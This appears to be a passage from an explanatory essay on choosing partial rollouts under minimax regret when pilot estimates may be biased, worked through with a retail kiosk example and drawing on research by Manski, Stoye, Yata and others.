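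Suppose the pilot were so large that it revealed the pilot effect exactly. If that effect is $30,000, the kiosks will gain between $10,000 and $50,000 per store in the rollout, and the chain should install them. If it is zero, the kiosks might gain or lose $20,000 per store, and more pilot data cannot show which. If the chain then puts kiosks in a share f of its stores, its average regret per store is (1 − f) × $20,000 when they help and f × $20,000 when they do harm. These two amounts add up to $20,000, so at least one of them is $10,000 or more.

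The same argument works for a pilot of any size, so no rule can have a maximum regret below k/2. With unlimited data and no bias, maximum regret would be zero.

Manski gives the minimax regret share for a known range of effects, which here becomes

share of stores = (pilot effect + k) / 2k

whenever the pilot effect is between −k and k. If the pilot effect is $10,000, the rollout effect is between −$10,000 and +$30,000, and the chain should install kiosks in 75% of its stores. Its regret is then at most $7,500 per store, compared with $10,000 if it installed them everywhere and $30,000 if it installed them nowhere.

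The range can be asymmetric. After a case like Kenya's, a chain might expect the effect to shrink by between zero and $20,000 per store. It can subtract the midpoint, $10,000, from the estimate and then use the model with k = $10,000.

### The cut-off and the share

A real pilot also has random error. Stoye solved this version of the problem in 2012, and Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended the solution to many estimates and more general limits on the effects. The minimax regret rule depends on whether k is above or below

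cut-off = √(π/2) × s ≈ 1.25 × s

If k is below the cut-off, the chain should approve any positive estimate, as if there were no bias. If k is above it, the chain should use

share of stores = Φ(X / √(2k²/π − s²))

When s = 1, the cut-off is 1.25. The chain's k of 2 is above that, so the share of remaining stores that get kiosks is Φ(X/1.24), where X is the pilot estimate in tens of thousands of dollars and 1.24 is √(8/π − 1). An estimate of +$10,000 leads to kiosks in 79% of the 360 remaining stores, or 284 stores, and an estimate of −$10,000 leads to kiosks in 21%.

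The cut-off comes from looking at pilot effects near zero. If the pilot effect is exactly zero, a bar of zero approves half the time, so its regret is k/2 when the rollout effect is +k. Now let the pilot effect be slightly negative, at −e, with the rollout effect at k − e. The chain has slightly less to lose but is more likely to turn the kiosks down:

regret ≈ (k − e) × (1/2 + 0.4 × e/s) ≈ k/2 + e × (0.4 × k/s − 1/2)

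When k is above 1.25s, the last term is positive and the bar of zero has a maximum regret above k/2, because with a precise pilot that bar rules out nearly every change that does slightly badly in the pilot but would do well in the rollout.

Above the cut-off, Yata's rule is equivalent to adding random noise to the estimate and approving the rollout if the total is positive. The noise is just large enough to raise the combined standard error to 0.8k, the point at which the last term vanishes. Maximum regret is then exactly k/2, the lowest possible. Below the cut-off, the pilot's standard error is already at least 0.8k, so adding noise would only increase maximum regret.

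The next table gives the maximum regret per store when k is $10,000.

| Standard error of the pilot | Bar of zero | Minimax regret rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (40 stores) | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| $5,000 (160 stores) | $5,300 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | $7,900 | $5,000 |
| zero | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Quadrupling the pilot therefore barely improves the chain's worst case, and makes it slightly worse if the bar is zero. A larger pilot still helps whenever the pilot effect is well away from zero. But a chain worried mainly about bias should spend money on making its pilot stores more representative before it pays to add more.

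### Many rules tie

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) tested the usual criteria for choosing a rule in problems like this one and found that two of them do not help.

A rule is inadmissible if another rule does at least as well at every possible effect and better at some. Without bias, the only admissible rules are those that approve when the estimate is above a bar, but with bias every rule is admissible. Even a rule that installs kiosks only after negative estimates is admissible, because the kiosks might lose $5,000 in the pilot and gain $15,000 in the rollout. In that case, this rule makes the right decision 69% of the time, while a bar of zero does so 31% of the time. The proof requires the normal model or something similar. If random errors could not exceed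 a fixed size, a few rules would be inadmissible, including a coin toss that ignored the data.

Maximin, the worst-payoff criterion, again recommends keeping the status quo whatever the pilot shows.

Minimax regret does narrow the choice, but above the cut-off infinitely many rules have the same maximum regret. One of them, which Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend, uses a straight line:

share of stores = (X + r) / 2r, for estimates between −r and r

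The chain installs kiosks everywhere if the estimate is above r and nowhere if it is below −r, where r solves r = k × (1 − 2Φ(−r/s)). For s = 1 and k = 2, r is 1.88, or $18,800.

| Estimate per store | Share under Yata's rule | Share under the straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| −$10,000 | 21% | 23% |
| $0 | 50% | 50% |
| +$5,000 | 66% | 63% |
| +$10,000 | 79% | 77% |
| +$20,000 | 95% | 100% |
| +$30,000 | 99% | 100% |

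Among tied rules that depend on the data in a similar way, the straight-line rule splits the stores over the narrowest range of estimates. It also tends to have lower regret when the pilot effect is large. If the pilot effect is $30,000, its worst-case regret is about $900 per store, compared with $1,500 for Yata's rule, which keeps some stores on the old checkouts whatever the estimate. Since the two have the same maximum regret, I see little reason to prefer Yata's.

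Both rules are open to the objection that a guarantee about the method may not justify the decision once the data are in. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, point out that above the cut-off, the least favourable prior sets the pilot effect at exactly zero. Someone with that prior would learn nothing from the pilot and would find a share of 10% as good as one of 79%. The case for 79% is therefore that it keeps the maximum regret at k/2, and not that the estimate has made a gain more likely under that prior. (Squaring regret, which leads to fractional rollouts even without bias, avoids this problem, because the pilot is informative under its least favourable prior.)

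### Evidence from several sites

An organisation may have pilots from several places, none quite like the place where it has to decide. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2021), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, consider a government deciding on a job programme using trials from other countries. Ordinary meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average effect across them. Manski objects that doctors choose treatments for their own patients, not for a population of studies.

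Ishihara and Kitagawa assume that the effects in two places can differ by at most a constant times the distance between their characteristics, such as unemployment and economic growth. They approve the rollout if a weighted sum of the estimates is positive, and choose the weights that minimise maximum regret. The maximum regret of a weighted sum depends only on its standard error and its largest possible bias.

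Suppose the chain is deciding on kiosks for its rural stores. A pilot in 40 small-town stores has a standard error of $10,000, and its effect is within $5,000 of the rural effect. A pilot in 160 city stores has a standard error of $5,000, but its effect could differ from the rural effect by up to $15,000. The simplest meta-analysis weights the pilots by precision, which puts 80% of the weight on the city pilot and gives a maximum regret of about $7,500 per store. Using only the small-town pilot gives a maximum regret of about $3,100 per store, and no other weighting gives a lower one.

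By a formula in Montiel Olea and colleagues, the city pilot would deserve some weight only if its effect were within about $9,200 of the rural one, however many stores it had. If even the nearest pilot is beyond that cut-off, their rules use that pilot alone. Ignoring a dozen precise studies from elsewhere seems extreme, but it follows from guarding against the worst case. Someone who thought large differences possible but unlikely would give the other studies some weight.

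Montiel Olea and colleagues based a two-country example on numbers from Ishihara and Kitagawa's application, which covers 14 trials in eight countries. The limit on the difference from the nearest country is 4.8 standard errors, far above the cut-off of 1.25. The maximum regret of the best all-or-nothing rule is about a third higher than that of the rules that split the population.

More sites, like a second pilot, do not help if they share the same bias. One small trial that Kenya's education ministry ran itself would have been more useful than ten that charities ran.

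### Is k just a guess?

The chain cannot learn k from the pilot, so it has to assume a value. But ignoring the bias means assuming that k is zero, which is usually less believable. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility," stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

Ishihara and Kitagawa suggest setting the limit by how much effects have varied between the places already studied. This works for differences between countries, but it cannot show what happens at full scale if every study was small.

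For the 40-store pilot, the exact value of k matters little. If the chain uses Yata's rule for k = $20,000 and there is no bias, its maximum regret is $2,700 per store instead of $1,700. If it uses a bar of zero and k is $20,000, its maximum regret is $10,500 instead of $10,000. The assumption about k matters more when the pilot is very precise. In the table for k = $10,000, when the standard error is $1,000, the maximum regret is $2,900 higher with a bar of zero than with the minimax regret rule.

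Managers can also ask how large k would have to be to change the decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues propose this for studies without random assignment, where the bias comes from factors that researchers could not observe. Under the straight-line rule, the chain should install kiosks in every store as long as k is below

X / (1 − 2Φ(−X/s))

or below 1.25s if the estimate is close to zero. After an estimate of +$10,000, the limit is about $14,600, so managers who disagree about whether k is $5,000 or $12,000 can still agree on a full rollout.

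This limit is generous even when the evidence is weak. After an estimate of only +$2,000, the limit is $12,600, although kiosks could then easily lose $10,000 per store. The rule approves a full rollout in that case because the pilot's random error already made the decision hard to predict. That is a reason to choose the rule in advance, but it won't reassure managers who have already seen the estimate.

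A chain with a record of past rollouts has a better option. If it left a few stores out of each one, it can compare the effect after the rollout with the pilot's estimate and work out how large the bias usually is. With a normal prior and a bias that averages zero and is unrelated to the rollout effect, the Bayesian bar becomes

T = −m × (s² + variance of the bias) / v

where m and v are the mean and variance of past rollout effects. If changes lose $5,000 on average with a standard deviation of $10,000, the bar for the 40-store pilot is $5,000 without bias. A bias with a standard deviation of $10,000 doubles it to $10,000. Even an unlimited pilot would lower it only to $5,000, because the variance of the bias does not shrink.

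### Is a partial rollout fair or practical?

Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only all-or-nothing rules, arguing that they are easier for authorities to run and treat everyone in the population the same. This restriction often raises maximum regret only slightly. With a single pilot, the increase is about 5% if k is twice the standard error and 16% if k is three times the standard error, and maximum regret can never double.

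A weighted coin toss for the whole chain would also treat every store alike. Yata notes that a 79% chance of installing kiosks everywhere has the same expected regret as a certain rollout to 79% of stores. But the coin toss makes the decision entirely right or entirely wrong, and few managers could defend it to a board.

Manski defends the partial rollout by comparing it to a diversified investment portfolio. In a hypothetical epidemic, everyone will die without treatment, and exactly one of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment and save everybody or nobody, or it can give each treatment to half the population and save half for certain. Manski thinks a reasonable person could choose either policy. If the disease comes in two waves, however, splitting the treatments in the first wave lets the agency learn which one works in time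 to save everyone in the second.

The argument about new data is stronger for most rollouts. If the chain picks 284 of the 360 stores at random for kiosks, comparing them with the other 76 after a year gives a standard error of about $4,100. This comparison measures the effect in the rollout stores, under the managers who will run the kiosks, which a second pilot in volunteer stores would not do.

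Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, limits the recommendation to cases "absent large fixed costs or deontological considerations", that is, considerations of duty or principle. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, discusses one such consideration, a preference for equal treatment. This objection to treating people differently is strong for a pension or a criminal sentence and weak for a change to a checkout page. It is also weaker if the split is temporary and random, because everyone then has the same chance of getting the change early.

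*Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that regulators allow partial marketing of a new drug while long-term trials run, and permit more treatment as the evidence gets stronger. Slides on the National Academies website suggest that the FDA could do this by granting limited-term sales licences. The slides describe this approach as second-best to randomly assigning all patients to the old treatment or the new drug.

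Partial approval would deter sponsors from testing useless drugs less than strict tests do. Under either sharing rule, a useless drug would get half the market on average, so its sponsor would gain as much from a trial as if the regulator approved every drug with a positive estimate. A regulator could reduce that gain by capping profits during the trial period, or by issuing licences only after a trial that a useless drug would probably fail.

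A partial rollout also cannot show effects that appear only when everyone adopts the change, such as a rise in kiosk prices once the whole chain depends on the supplier. Interference between stores can distort its results, as it can in a pilot.
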